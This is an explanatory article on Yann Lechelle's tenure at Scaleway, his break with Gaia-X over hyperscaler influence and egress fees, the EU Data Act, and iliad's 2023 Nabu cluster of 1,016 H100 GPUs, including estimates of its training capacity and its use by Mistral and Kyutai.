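# Yann Lechelle, European computing sovereignty and Scaleway's 2023 GPU cluster

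## Yann Lechelle, Scaleway and the order of events

Yann Lechelle is a French technology entrepreneur who argues that Europe should own and buy more of the computing it depends on. He now chairs Probabl, the company behind scikit-learn, a widely used open-source machine learning library. In March 2020 he became chief executive of Scaleway, a Paris cloud company that belongs to Xavier Niel's telecoms business, the iliad Group. The press reported his departure in December 2022. In September 2023 iliad announced that it had bought 1,016 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the leading hardware for training AI models, and that Scaleway would rent them out. By then Scaleway had a new chief executive, Damien Lucas.

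Lechelle's arguments and iliad's purchase are both part of the debate over digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or region to control the technology it depends on. Both are also connected to Scaleway, so it is easy to credit him with the purchase.

Lechelle worked in start-ups before moving to the cloud business. He took an MBA at INSEAD, the French business school, and in 2009 founded Appsfire, a mobile software company, with Ouriel Ohayon, according to *Yann Lechelle*, a profile in the Zonebourse company database. From 2015 to 2019 he was chief operating officer of Snips, a Paris company that four other people had founded in 2013. Snips made voice assistants that ran on the user's own device, so speech did not have to go to a data centre. The smart-speaker maker Sonos bought Snips at the end of 2019.

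Lechelle joined Scaleway within months. *Yann Lechelle joins Scaleway as CEO alongside Arnaud de Bermingham as President* (Bell, 2020) reprints the company's release of 2 March 2020, which made the appointment effective that day. De Bermingham, the previous chief executive, chose Lechelle and stayed on as president. Scaleway then had 250 employees. Lechelle's speaker biography for a 2026 conference, PyCon DE's *Yann Lechelle*, credits him with "tripling the team to 600 people", although 600 is only 2.4 times 250. The two counts may cover different parts of the business, but the company grew fast either way.

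### What Scaleway sells, and how small it was

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet instead of buying and running them. Amazon started the business in 2006 by letting other companies use the server capacity it had built for peak shopping seasons. France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, describes the usual three layers of cloud services in its *Avis n° 23-A-08 du 29 juin 2023* (2023). The bottom layer is infrastructure, where the customer rents servers, storage and network connections and installs and manages its own software. The middle layer is the platform, where the provider also runs the operating system, databases and development tools, and the customer supplies only its application. The top layer is finished software, such as email in a browser. A clinic that wants online booking could rent a bare server and build everything, upload its own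 booking program to a platform, or subscribe to a booking service that someone else runs.

Scaleway works mostly in the lower two layers. It grew out of Online, a web-hosting business Niel started in 1999. Jacob (2020), in *Yann Lechelle joins Scaleway as CEO*, reported that when Lechelle arrived, Scaleway sold public cloud services, dedicated servers (whole machines for a single customer) and space in its data centres, four in France and one in the Netherlands. According to iliad, Scaleway's sister brands in the group include Free, an internet and mobile operator in France, and Play in Poland.

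Scaleway was tiny compared with the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers. In 2020 it had 0.8% of the European market for rented infrastructure, against 4% for OVHcloud, its larger French rival. Those figures come from a KPMG study used in a thesis on digital sovereignty by two engineering students, Romain Fouilland and Godefroy Galas, which *La guerre du cloud doit avoir lieu !* (Annales des Mines, 2023) summarises. Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled about 70% of the European cloud market across infrastructure, platforms and software, which was worth €63 billion in 2021. The French regulator put Amazon's share of infrastructure and platform revenue in France that year at 46%, and Microsoft's at 17%. Scaleway's 2022 revenue was €103.2 million according to Craft, a data aggregator, so the figure deserves some caution. OVHcloud (2022) reported €788 million for the year to August 2022.

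Scaleway is smaller than the American hyperscalers, but not because it charges more. Fouilland and Galas found that Scaleway and OVHcloud charged about $0.10 an hour for a standard rented server, while the hyperscalers charged about $0.15. They concluded that the Americans were ahead mainly in marketing and ease of use, and that European buyers should trust the suppliers they already had.

The regulator's analysis suggests a harder problem. Customers usually look for one provider that can cover everything they need, which favours the companies with the longest catalogues. The hyperscalers also give promising start-ups credits for free cloud use, which Fouilland and Galas put at $100,000 on average. A start-up that builds its product around one provider's tools then finds it expensive to leave (known as lock-in), so a rival's cheaper servers are of limited use to it. Egress fees, the charges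 for moving data out, add to the cost of leaving. At the rate of about $0.05 per gigabyte that the students recorded in June 2022, a company with a million gigabytes would pay $50,000 to move its data elsewhere.

The hyperscalers do not appear to have lost market share since then. In The French Tech Journal's *Scaleway CEO Damien Lucas* (2026), Lucas put their share at about 85% of a European market of roughly €80 billion. Lucas is a competitor, and his estimate may not count the same services as the earlier 70%, but it does not suggest that European providers have recovered.

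### Why AI training needs a cluster

The main AI hardware that companies rent at the infrastructure layer is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with many small cores that calculate in parallel. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but modern AI models need similar arithmetic, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers, and GPUs do it far faster than ordinary processors.

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training. The computer gives the model a batch of text, has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), and measures how wrong the predictions were. It then works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes all the changes at once. It repeats these steps with the next batch until it has gone through all the text. Running the finished model, called inference, uses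 only the prediction step, and the weights stay fixed.

A rule of thumb gives a sense of the quantities. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token; training takes about 6. The larger difference is in the volume of text. Take a fairly small model with 7 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens:

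6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

At a realistic sustained rate of 400 trillion FLOP per second, one H100 would take more than six and a half years. A thousand would take about two and a half days if coordinating them added no time.

GPUs training a model together lose time exchanging results, so a cluster needs more than a large number of chips in one building. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU processes its own share of the batch, then all of them must combine their corrections before any can start the next step. One slow connection delays them all. Memory is also limited. The H100 that Scaleway offered for smaller jobs has 80 gigabytes, while a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes before training has begun. Such a model has to be split across several chips, which exchange results constantly. Scaleway's cluster therefore has a separate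 high-speed network as well as fast links between the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Accelerating AI Development in Europe* describes both.

Inference is easier to spread across machines than training. Users' requests do not depend on one another, so a provider can add machines one at a time, and a small model fits on a single GPU or, as with Snips, on a household device. In 2023, Scaleway offered both the cluster and separate H100s for applications that used one or two GPUs at a time. A customer who rented a thousand of those separately would still not have had a machine suited to training one large model.

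The hyperscalers operated on a much larger scale in this field too. NVIDIA (2023) announced in March that Amazon's forthcoming clusters could link up to 20,000 H100s, roughly twenty times the number iliad bought.

### Who was in charge when iliad bought the GPUs

The trade publication Le Monde Informatique reported on 20 December 2022 that Lechelle was leaving the chief executive's post. Lucas, who had co-founded the video-software company Anevia, took over in early 2023, according to his RAISE Summit speaker biography, *Damien Lucas*. The Zonebourse database lists a later date, 17 May 2023, for both the end of Lechelle's mandate and the start of Lucas's. It may use the date of a legal filing, which can come months after the actual handover. iliad announced the GPU purchase on 26 September 2023, a date that Scaleway (2023) repeated in a release the following week. Lucas was chief executive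 by then, and Lechelle had been gone for more than four months even by the Zonebourse date.

A company can also announce a decision long after making it, so these dates alone do not rule out that Lechelle helped plan the cluster. The other evidence suggests that he did not, though none of it is conclusive. In its results for the first nine months of 2023, iliad (2023) told investors that it had acquired the machine, through Scaleway, during the third quarter, so in July at the earliest. NVIDIA says Scaleway built the cluster in two months. An earlier, undated Scaleway notice about the H100s for small jobs names no executive, but it describes ChatGPT as the fastest-growing consumer app in history, a description that spread in February 2023, after the reports that Lechelle was leaving.

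The size of the investment points to Scaleway's parent company, iliad. The group put its AI investment at €200 million, nearly twice Scaleway's revenue for the whole of 2022. Scaleway could hardly have paid for that out of its own business, whereas iliad's capital spending was €1.64 billion in nine months. In March 2024, iliad (2024) described Aude Durand as the executive responsible for the group's AI strategy and as chair of Scaleway, but did not say when she took on either role. Niel, Lucas and iliad's chief executive, Thomas Reynaud, made the public case for the purchase. DatacenterDynamics' *French telco Iliad acquires Nvidia DGX SuperPOD with 1,016 H100 GPUs* quotes all three.

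There is no known evidence that Lechelle helped prepare the purchase of the thousand GPUs, and he has made no known comment on it. He contributed to Scaleway by running the company while it hired many of the people and built much of the cloud business that the cluster later joined.

### Probabl, and two meanings of "open"

After Scaleway, Lechelle turned from renting out machines to software. Scikit-learn, the library at the centre of Probabl, helps programmers find patterns in data and use them to make predictions, such as which customers are likely to cancel a subscription. Most of this work runs on ordinary processors and needs no GPU cluster. The library was developed largely at Inria, the French national research institute for computing. The French government offered Inria tens of millions of euros to develop it further, on condition that the researchers produced a plan for lasting funding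 backed by private investment. Gaël Varoquaux, one of scikit-learn's founders, admits in *Promoting open source from Inria to Probabl* that this was not his strength and says the team began talking to Lechelle for that reason. Lechelle gives much the same account in Sifted: "This is why they came to me, an entrepreneur."

Inria spun off Probabl in 2023, and Inria's scikit-learn maintainers joined as co-founders, according to scikit-learn's *Institutional support*. Lechelle has since taken his case to parliament. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2026) records him at a hearing on 26 March 2026 as head of Probabl, representing EuroStack, an association of European technology suppliers.

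Scikit-learn is fully open source, so anyone can read the code, change it, rebuild the library from scratch and distribute the result. With AI models, "open" often means less. When a developer releases a model with open weights, others can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and train it further. They may not be able to rebuild it, because the developer may have withheld the training data and training code. For a model to be open source, the developer must publish what others need to inspect, change and rebuild it.

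The difference between open weights and open source matters to a buyer who worries about dependence. Open weights give a good deal of protection because a company that holds a copy can move it from one cloud to another, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. But the company still relies on the developer for the next version, unless it can afford to train its own. Open source removes more of that reliance, though it does not determine who earns the money. Varoquaux complained that commercial products, including Amazon's SageMaker, profit from scikit-learn while giving nothing back to the open-source projects they build on.

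Lucas told The French Tech Journal in 2026 that Scaleway had written its own cloud software from open-source components and paid for no outside licences, but that it still bought all its GPUs and ordinary processors from the United States. "This is a major dependency," he said.

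## Lechelle's case for a European cloud: the Gaia-X dispute of 2020–2021

While he ran Scaleway, Lechelle made his case for European computing mainly in a dispute over Gaia-X, a Franco-German project to set common rules for cloud services. Scaleway was one of its 22 founding members in June 2020. On 18 November 2021, during the project's annual summit, it announced that it would not renew its membership. Lechelle explained the decision in a Scaleway blog post, *Full steam ahead towards a true multi-cloud offering*. He argued that the largest American cloud providers had gained too much influence over rules meant to make customers less dependent on them, and that Europe needed binding law instead.

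### What Gaia-X was for

Gaia-X began with the fear among German carmakers and other manufacturers that they would lose control of the data they were moving to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Digital Sovereignty, European Strength and the Data and Cloud Economy* (Tardieu and Otto, 2021), written by two of the project's leaders, names the obstacles Gaia-X was supposed to remove. Customers could not easily move to another provider (portability) or exchange data with companies on other clouds (interoperability). They also lacked what Tardieu and Otto call data sovereignty, a reliable way to set terms for how others used their data.

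Gaia-X's founders planned to write standards rather than build a European hyperscaler. France had tried something similar to a hyperscaler in 2012 with two state-backed companies, Numergy and Cloudwatt, but gave up in early 2015 because customers never came. Urban, Kronlage-Dammers and colleagues (2021) explain Gaia-X's method in *We continue to work on Gaia-X for more digital sovereignty*. A provider describes its service in a standard form, including details such as technical interfaces, security and data protection. An outside certifier checks the description where necessary, and the service goes into a shared catalogue. A hospital could then search the catalogue for storage that keeps records in Europe, and for another company's analysis software that works with it.

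Many people expected Gaia-X to be more than a catalogue, and Lechelle recalls that some called it an "Airbus of the cloud". He tried to correct them in April 2021, writing in Scaleway's *GAIA-X evolutions* that the project "should not be seen as a driver towards greater strategic autonomy". He described it as a way to get more Europeans using the cloud, on shared rules. By November he was telling InCyber, in *Scaleway slams the door on Gaia-X*, that a European cloud was "a matter of digital sovereignty and strategic independence", and that Gaia-X left the dominant companies far too much room. He was now criticising Gaia-X partly for failing to provide the autonomy that he had said in April it was not meant to provide.

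### From founding member to critic

The 22 founders, half French and half German, wanted different things from the start. Lechelle contrasts the three French cloud companies with German members such as BMW and Deutsche Bank, which mostly bought cloud services from outside Europe. He sat on the board, which met weekly, and almost ten of his 300 to 350 employees worked on Gaia-X part-time in its first year.

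The first big argument was over who could govern it. Lechelle says he threatened to pull Scaleway out if non-European companies could take part in running the board, and that he used his veto to stop a "disastrous decision". He does not give its exact terms. Tardieu and Otto do not mention a veto, but they do confirm the disagreement, which they call the main hurdle of summer 2020. The founders settled it by admitting non-European companies as members and keeping them off the board. (InCyber reported that American and Chinese companies sat on the board without votes. That contradicts Tardieu and Otto, and Lechelle himself told Computer Weekly's *Growing pains* that the foreign influence was "largely indirect and tactical".)

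In April 2021 the Gaia-X board admitted 212 new members. Lechelle welcomed them in public, but later wrote that he would have liked criteria to keep out companies part-owned by foreign governments, and named Palantir and Huawei. He feared that such companies would cite their membership as proof they contributed to European sovereignty. But he accepted that non-European companies had a legitimate place in Gaia-X, given how much of the European market they served.

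Scaleway lost its board seat in the June 2021 election, leaving OVHcloud as the only cloud company to keep one. Three trade associations joined the board, which Lechelle thought gave their non-European members a way onto it after all. In October, according to Data Center Dynamics' *EU's Gaia-X initiative suffering chaos and infighting*, he said the project's "pure intent" was unlikely to survive. He had served on the board, but he had also just lost his place on it. He also had products to sell, and his post presents Scaleway's multi-cloud products, which let customers run work across several providers, as already delivering what Gaia-X had only promised.

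### The fall in market share

As evidence that the market was unbalanced, Lechelle cited figures from the market research firm Synergy Research Group. Its *European Cloud Providers Double in Size but Lose Market Share* (2021) put European providers' share of the European cloud market at 27% at the start of 2017 and "well under 16%" in mid-2021. He quoted the figures correctly but left out that European providers had more than doubled their revenue over the same period. Their share fell because the whole market had grown almost fourfold.

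Synergy's analyst, John Dinsdale, attributed this to scale. The three American leaders had invested over €14 billion in Europe in the previous four quarters, about 135 times Scaleway's revenue for 2022. Lechelle put more weight on the difficulty of changing supplier. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies, because a law that makes switching easier doesn't limit how much a rival can spend on construction.

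Gaia-X can hardly have caused the decline. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers Struggle to Reverse Market Share Losses* (2021) shows that the European share was already below 16% in the third quarter of 2020, months before the board admitted the new members. Lechelle worried that Gaia-X would add barriers to a market where European companies were already losing share, but he did not claim that it had caused the decline.

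European providers' share of their local market has since stopped falling. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) puts it at 29% in 2017, slightly higher than in the earlier figures, then 15% in 2022 and about the same since. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70% of the market. Damien Lucas's 2026 estimate of 85% for the hyperscalers may be so high because it matches the combined share of all non-European providers.

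### Committees that a small company could not staff

Lechelle's most specific complaint was about the technical committees, where members drafted the standards. Once the hyperscalers joined, he wrote, their "tech diplomats" flooded the other members with proposals and comments. There were about 100 meetings a month, and he thought that even four to eight people working full-time, 1% or 2% of Scaleway's 400 employees, would not be enough.

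His numbers are plausible. InCyber reported that five or six Scaleway engineers were working on Gaia-X. To cover every meeting, each would have had to attend about 18 a month, or nearly one every working day, in addition to reading drafts. A company with thousands of engineers can easily spare that many people.

It is harder to establish whether the hyperscalers used their numbers to slow the work. Lechelle gives no count of comments by company and no example of a rule they changed. In its 2023 opinion on the cloud market, the Autorité de la concurrence reported strong criticism of the hyperscalers' presence in the working groups and of their "supposed" wish to slow or complicate discussions. It said "certain stakeholders" had linked this to the poor results. Scaleway was among the companies it heard, so this is partly the same complaint. The regulator itself argued that the leading companies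 have little reason to develop standards that would help their customers leave.

Better support for Lechelle's case came later from Francesco Bonfiglio, Gaia-X's chief executive in 2021. That year he had answered Lechelle by saying that the project's rules were open, transparent and non-discriminatory. In the AI Now Institute's *Why Europe's Cloud Ambitions Have Failed*, he still defends the open membership, which he says competition law required. But he calls it a mistake to have let "external and internal lobbies" remove or dilute requirements. That is close to Lechelle's charge, although Bonfiglio does not say in that passage which lobbies he means.

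The delays also had other causes. The press reported heavy bureaucracy and disagreement among the members about basic aims. Urban and colleagues, who work on Sovereign Cloud Stack, an open-source cloud project with German government funding, thought that working collectively was inherently slow. They wrote that many organisations need time to agree on common interfaces, while one dominant company can decide quickly.

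Lechelle expected the resulting standards to suit the companies that had flooded the committees. He pointed to the draft of Gaia-X's strictest certification label. He called its phrase "European control" meaningless and objected that the draft promised "control" over lock-in rather than a reduction in it. He also complained that the draft did not mention extraterritoriality, the reach of foreign law into Europe. This objection is weak because the passage he quotes requires "immunity to non-European laws". Urban and colleagues read the strictest label as open only to platforms under the full operational control of European companies, which would exclude the hyperscalers' own services.

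Lechelle's fear on that point did not come true. Gaia-X's later chief executive, Ulrich Ahle, said that only providers with headquarters in Europe could offer the highest level of sovereignty, according to Channel Dive's *Gaia-X warns US hyperscalers about selling sovereignty*. But a strict label helps European providers only if customers ask for it, and seven years after the launch, Il Sole 24 Ore judged that Gaia-X had yet to prove there was demand.

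### Why others stayed

Tardieu and Otto let the Americans in because they expected non-European companies to go on running most of Europe's large data centres, and a standard for moving between clouds would be of little use if those companies ignored it. They wanted the hyperscalers to adopt the standard and public investment to go to smaller European providers, especially those running equipment close to factories and other users.

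This is a good answer to anyone who wanted a purely European club, but a weaker one to Lechelle, who had accepted foreign members and wanted limits on what they could do. Computer Weekly's *Gaia-X founding member Scaleway exits project over misgivings about its future direction* reported that the European Commission's competition department had approved the membership rules by the time of the November summit. But an equal right to attend a hundred meetings is more useful to a company with enough staff to attend them.

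Some of those who stayed shared his doubts. Urban and colleagues warned that soft criteria would undermine digital sovereignty, which they took to include the ability to understand and change software as well as data protection. They also noted that the labels did not yet reward open technology. Clever Cloud, a French company that sells platform services, called Scaleway's exit a "wake-up call" and complained that members' concerns were being looked down on. OVHcloud said it was not the time to give up. They thought they could still change Gaia-X from within, whereas Lechelle said he had had no influence there for months.

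### Lock-in and egress fees

Lechelle also thought Gaia-X was neglecting egress fees, which he called a "crucial angle" that nobody was covering. Gaia-X's technical standards might make it possible to move data, but they did not address the cost of doing so.

The Autorité de la concurrence largely supported his view in June 2023. It found that the fees were potentially unrelated to what a transfer costs the provider, and attributed them to commercial strategy in a heading of its full opinion. Because providers charge by volume, customers cannot easily predict the bill. The fees also affect customers that never leave their provider. A company that stores its records with one provider and analyses them with another may pay each time data moves between the two, which discourages it from using a second provider.

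The Autorité was also concerned about cloud credits, which Lechelle's post does not mention. Almost every provider offers free trials worth at most about a thousand euros, usually for no more than three months. The larger providers also run support programmes for start-ups, worth up to several hundred thousand euros over several years. The Autorité doubted that every provider could afford to match these programmes and warned that they could lock in the customers most likely to grow.

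Abolishing egress fees would leave much of the lock-in in place. If an application uses one provider's database service, switching to another's means rewriting the code that depends on it, even when moving the data is free. In the opinion, the regulator studied the market's risks but did not rule on whether any company had broken competition law.

### From voluntary codes to the Data Act

Finally, Lechelle argued that companies would not fix this voluntarily. An association called SWIPO had already written codes of conduct on switching providers, but he wrote that Amazon had signed up only three services, and Google and Microsoft none. He called for "hard law, at EU level" because he expected another voluntary scheme to preserve the status quo.

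This part of his case has held up best. The Autorité agreed in 2023 that self-regulation had produced no common technical standards and that regulation looked more suitable. In the preamble to the Data Act, a law on access to data and switching cloud providers, European legislators similarly cited the "limited uptake" of the voluntary codes that the EU had encouraged in 2018.

The Act entered into force on 11 January 2024. Since then, providers have been allowed to charge departing customers only the direct cost of switching. From 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all, including egress fees. Most of the Act has applied since 12 September 2025. Customers need to give at most two months' notice, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. If that is technically impossible, the provider must justify the delay and finish within seven months. Providers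 of basic infrastructure must also help customers get comparable results from the new service, and sellers of platforms and software must offer open interfaces free of charge.

The ban does not cover customers that use two clouds side by side. Providers can still charge them egress fees after January 2027, although only at cost. Google offers such transfers free, according to Computer Weekly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that providers can also still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, so leaving a provider might be expensive even when moving the data is free. The Act does not restrict cloud credits.

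The Commission proposed changes on 19 November 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* that the version member states were discussing in mid-2026 would exempt some older contracts from most of the switching rules but keep the ban on switching charges. That version would also state explicitly that proportionate early termination penalties are legal.

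### AI and GPUs in his statements

None of Lechelle's known statements about Gaia-X from 2020 to 2022 mentions AI or GPUs. His blog post refers to "compute power", but he means the ordinary servers that Scaleway rented out alongside storage. Tardieu and Otto did connect Gaia-X with AI. They hoped that manufacturers, hospitals and others would share enough data to develop industrial AI, but they did not discuss chips. A debate on GPUs and sovereignty followed in 2022.

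Lechelle's argument needs further steps to apply to AI training. He wanted customers to be able to move between existing cloud companies, but the right to leave Amazon is of limited use to a developer if no European provider has a large enough cluster to rent. In June 2023, three months before iliad announced its purchase, the Autorité de la concurrence noted that large language models needed a great deal of computing power, and that smaller cloud companies able to meet such new needs might overcome some of the barriers that had held them back.

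## The 2023 GPU cluster: what was bought, what it could train and who used it

In November 2022, ten months before iliad announced its cluster, the group's chief executive, Thomas Reynaud, published an essay on cloud sovereignty that did not discuss AI. Laurent Daudet, who ran the French AI start-up LightOn, replied that a European cloud without the right GPUs would be no use to companies like his, though the two men agreed on almost everything else.

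### Reynaud and Daudet on what a sovereign cloud needs

Reynaud (2022), in *Pour une souveraineté européenne sur le Cloud et les données*, worried about Europe's dependence on American and Chinese suppliers and about the reach of American law. The Cloud Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American cloud companies in criminal investigations, even when the servers are in Europe. He therefore thought it simplistic to believe that whoever has the data centre has the data. He saw the contest as being about software, and pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are software companies first.

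Reynaud wrote that European providers could already meet more than 80% of customers' needs but lacked large public contracts like those that had helped the American cloud companies grow, so he proposed a "Buy European Act". Like Lechelle, who was still running Scaleway at the time, he thought the technology giants had gained too much influence over Gaia-X, whose impact he put at zero.

Daudet supported the Buy European Act, but in his reply ten days later, *Cloud souverain* (2022), he objected that computing hardware is not a commodity. Large language models needed Nvidia's most powerful GPUs, which the three American hyperscalers had offered for two years and no European provider offered. LightOn had to run its customers' models on an American cloud.

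His best example was BLOOM, an openly released language model with 176 billion parameters. The French state had spent the equivalent of several million euros to train it on Jean Zay, a public research supercomputer, but no French cloud company then had machines large enough to run it. At two bytes per parameter, BLOOM takes up 352 gigabytes, so it needs at least five GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

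Daudet accepted that mid-range servers made commercial sense for a company trying to meet 80% of the demand at reasonable cost. But he thought a sovereign cloud should aim higher, and that this would be fairly easy because it mostly meant buying hardware. Within a year, iliad had bought a thousand of the newer of the two Nvidia models he named. There is no known evidence that his reply influenced the purchase. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after he published the reply, which gave every cloud company a reason to want GPUs.

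### Niel's and Lucas's arguments for the purchase

In September 2023, Xavier Niel, iliad's founder and chairman, argued in the press pack issued with the announcement (iliad Group, 2023) that influence in AI requires computing power, which requires massive investment. He also presented the cluster as a matter of sovereignty: "in order to protect our data, we need platforms located within our borders."

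This is a weaker argument than the one Reynaud had made. Amazon can also put a data centre near Paris, and Reynaud had explained why that would not keep the data out of reach of American law. Scaleway's real advantage on this point is its French ownership. Even so, Nvidia supplied the chips, the network and much of the AI software. (Lechelle later argued that a European company at least owns the chips it has bought.)

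Niel also wanted French researchers who had left for the big American companies to come home, he said in Bloomberg's *Billionaire Xavier Niel Invests €200 Million in French AI Push* (2023), and he thought they would need good laboratories and computing power. He was not worried that American companies had far more money. He said that start-ups beat large companies because large companies are slow, and that OpenAI's main expense was answering ChatGPT users' queries, "not so much the research".

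Damien Lucas, Scaleway's chief executive, made a commercial argument for the cluster, saying it would help European companies develop AI faster and compete internationally. He wanted Scaleway to become the leading partner for all of Europe's AI companies. His statement in the press pack did not mention sovereignty, although Scaleway's marketing did.

### The machine

Scaleway called the cluster Nabuchodonosor, or Nabu, after a 15-litre champagne bottle. It consists of 127 Nvidia DGX H100 systems, each a server with eight H100 GPUs, for a total of 1,016. Scaleway's *Custom-built GPU Clusters* gives the GPUs' combined memory as 81,280 gigabytes. Each system has 640 gigabytes, enough to run the language model BLOOM.

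The GPUs inside a system exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink connections. Between systems they use a separate InfiniBand network, a type common in supercomputers, which gives each GPU a link of 400 gigabits per second. A full set of corrections for a model with 7 billion parameters is about 14 gigabytes. A GPU can send that over this link in a little more than a quarter of a second, compared with nearly two minutes over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second. Training repeats the exchange many thousands of times. The network has enough capacity for all the GPUs to send at full speed at once.

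When a thousand GPUs work together for weeks, some will fail. Customers therefore save the state of the model (a checkpoint) at regular intervals, so they can restart from the last checkpoint instead of from the beginning. Nabu has 1.8 petabytes of fast storage for checkpoints and training data, and each system can write to it at more than 15 gigabytes per second.

Scaleway had Nvidia build the whole cluster to Nvidia's standard design because it wanted to start quickly, according to its head of hardware research, Yann-Guirec Manac'h. He was speaking in The Next Platform's *The Champagne Bottle Of AI Supercomputers*, an article that Nvidia sponsored. Scaleway also offered Jeroboam, named after a smaller bottle, which has 16 H100s in two systems. It suits companies training smaller, more specialised models.

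### What the €200 million paid for

Scaleway used the figure of €200 million for iliad's total investment in AI. According to Bloomberg, half was for a new research laboratory in Paris, and the rest was for supercomputing and for stakes in start-ups such as Mistral AI and Poolside AI. Some press reports mistakenly gave the figure as the price of the cluster. Digital TV Europe's *Xavier Niel's Iliad sets out plan to create European AI champion*, for example, reported that Niel was investing the whole sum in "an AI supercomputer".

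iliad has not published a price for the machine. Its press pack mentions only the "over €100 million" for the laboratory, and so does the statement that the iliad Group (2023) made to investors that November. In its results for the full year, the iliad Group included the supercomputer in its French capital spending without a separate figure. If the €200 million total is right, the cluster cost less than €100 million.

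Light Reading's *Iliad plots €200M splurge on AI* quotes Ben Barringer, an analyst at the investment manager Quilter Cheviot, as telling the Financial Times that the whole €200 million programme could be "a drop in the ocean", given that training one large language model cost about $100 million.

### The claim to be Europe's most powerful

iliad called Nabu the most powerful "cloud-native" AI supercomputer in Europe, meaning roughly that customers could rent it as a cloud service. Less than two months earlier, the German translation company DeepL had made a similar claim. Alsop (2023), in *DeepL deploys largest NVIDIA DGX H100 SuperPOD in Europe*, reported that DeepL had installed 68 of the same Nvidia systems in Sweden, or 544 GPUs, to train its own models.

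Both claims could have been true when the companies made them. DeepL had the largest machine of this type in August, and iliad announced one almost twice the size in September. DeepL also did not rent its machine out, so iliad's claim did not cover it.

iliad's broader claim, which Bloomberg reported, was that Nabu was Europe's most powerful supercomputer for AI research and would rank 15th in the world. This is doubtful. Two public research machines with thousands of GPUs, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, already ranked third and fourth in the world in June 2023. The ranking uses high-precision arithmetic that AI training does not need, so it is an imperfect guide, but iliad gave no AI benchmark that put Nabu ahead of them.

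### What it could train

Scaleway advertises a peak of 4,021 quadrillion operations per second for the cluster, or about 3,958 trillion per GPU. That peak applies to very short, 8-bit numbers, and only when the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros. Developers in 2023 mostly trained with 16-bit numbers and could not skip anything. Each of these differences halves the speed, which leaves 989 trillion FLOP per second. Allowing for the time lost to coordination, it is reasonable to assume that the GPUs achieve 40% of this peak:

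1,016 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

At that rate the cluster performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. It would need about 288 days to reach 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 7 million GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour). *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) states that large models now need millions of GPU-hours for training alone. Nabu could in principle complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run, but a single customer would have to rent the whole cluster for most of a year. The same run would take about 15 days on 20,000 H100s, the size of cluster that Amazon was planning in 2023. Nabu was therefore well suited to medium-sized models but slow for frontier models, even when it was new.

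### Mistral and the start-ups

Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, was Nabu's best-known commercial user. In November 2023 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said at Scaleway's conference that his team was using the cluster and that it was performing very well. In December Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model that Scaleway says Mistral trained on Nabu.

Mixtral is a good example of what a cluster this size can train. It has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token, which reduces the computation needed for training. Most of the parameters belong to groups called experts, eight in each layer of the model, and a small router picks two of the eight for every token. By the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter in use, training takes about 77 billion FLOP per token, so Nabu could process roughly 13 trillion tokens in a month. Mistral AI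 reported in *Mixtral of experts* (2023) that the model matched or beat GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on most standard tests.

Mistral also relied on CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs. In its announcement, Mistral thanked both Scaleway and CoreWeave for technical support during training, but did not say how much of the work each one hosted. CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds* later quoted Mistral co-founder Timothée Lacroix as saying that Mistral's models "were trained 100% on CoreWeave infrastructure". CoreWeave does not specify which models he meant, and the page is mainly about newer chips than the H100. But a leading European AI company clearly went on using an American supplier after Nabu opened.

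Smaller companies could get access through a start-up programme that Scaleway and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, set up with Meta and Station F, Niel's start-up campus in Paris. NVIDIA reported that selected French start-ups would be able to use H100s in the cluster, for which Scaleway was offering cloud credits. A few months earlier, the French competition regulator had worried about hyperscalers offering such credits.

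### Kyutai and the cost of research

The laboratory that took half of the €200 million became Kyutai, a non-profit that Niel launched in November 2023. Kyutai (2023) announced nearly €300 million in funding. iliad and the shipping company CMA CGM gave €100 million each, and the third founder was Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. Kyutai's first researchers came mostly from Meta, Google DeepMind and other large companies, as Niel had hoped. Kyutai promised to publish its research openly, and Scaleway provided the computing.

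In July 2024 Kyutai presented Moshi, a voice assistant that can listen and speak at the same time. The laboratory said it would share the code and weights (Kyutai, 2024). The model's documentation, *moshika pytorch bf16* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024), lists the hardware as 127 DGX systems from Scaleway with 1,016 H100s, the same size as Nabu.

Kyutai then gave outside researchers its training logs, which is unusual. López-Rauhut and colleagues used them to calculate that the whole project, including failed experiments, took 372 GPU-years of computing, or more than 3 million GPU-hours. That is equivalent to using all of Nabu for about 134 days. The project lasted nine months, so Kyutai used the equivalent of about half the cluster on average. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Kyutai also rented machines elsewhere for three months, and the researchers had no detailed data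 on those.

Training the final versions of Moshi's components took less than 4% of the total. The team used 71% for designing the model and tuning its settings, and almost 14% for debugging and failed runs. Another 11% went to safety analyses and to tests that changed or removed one part of the model at a time to see whether it mattered.

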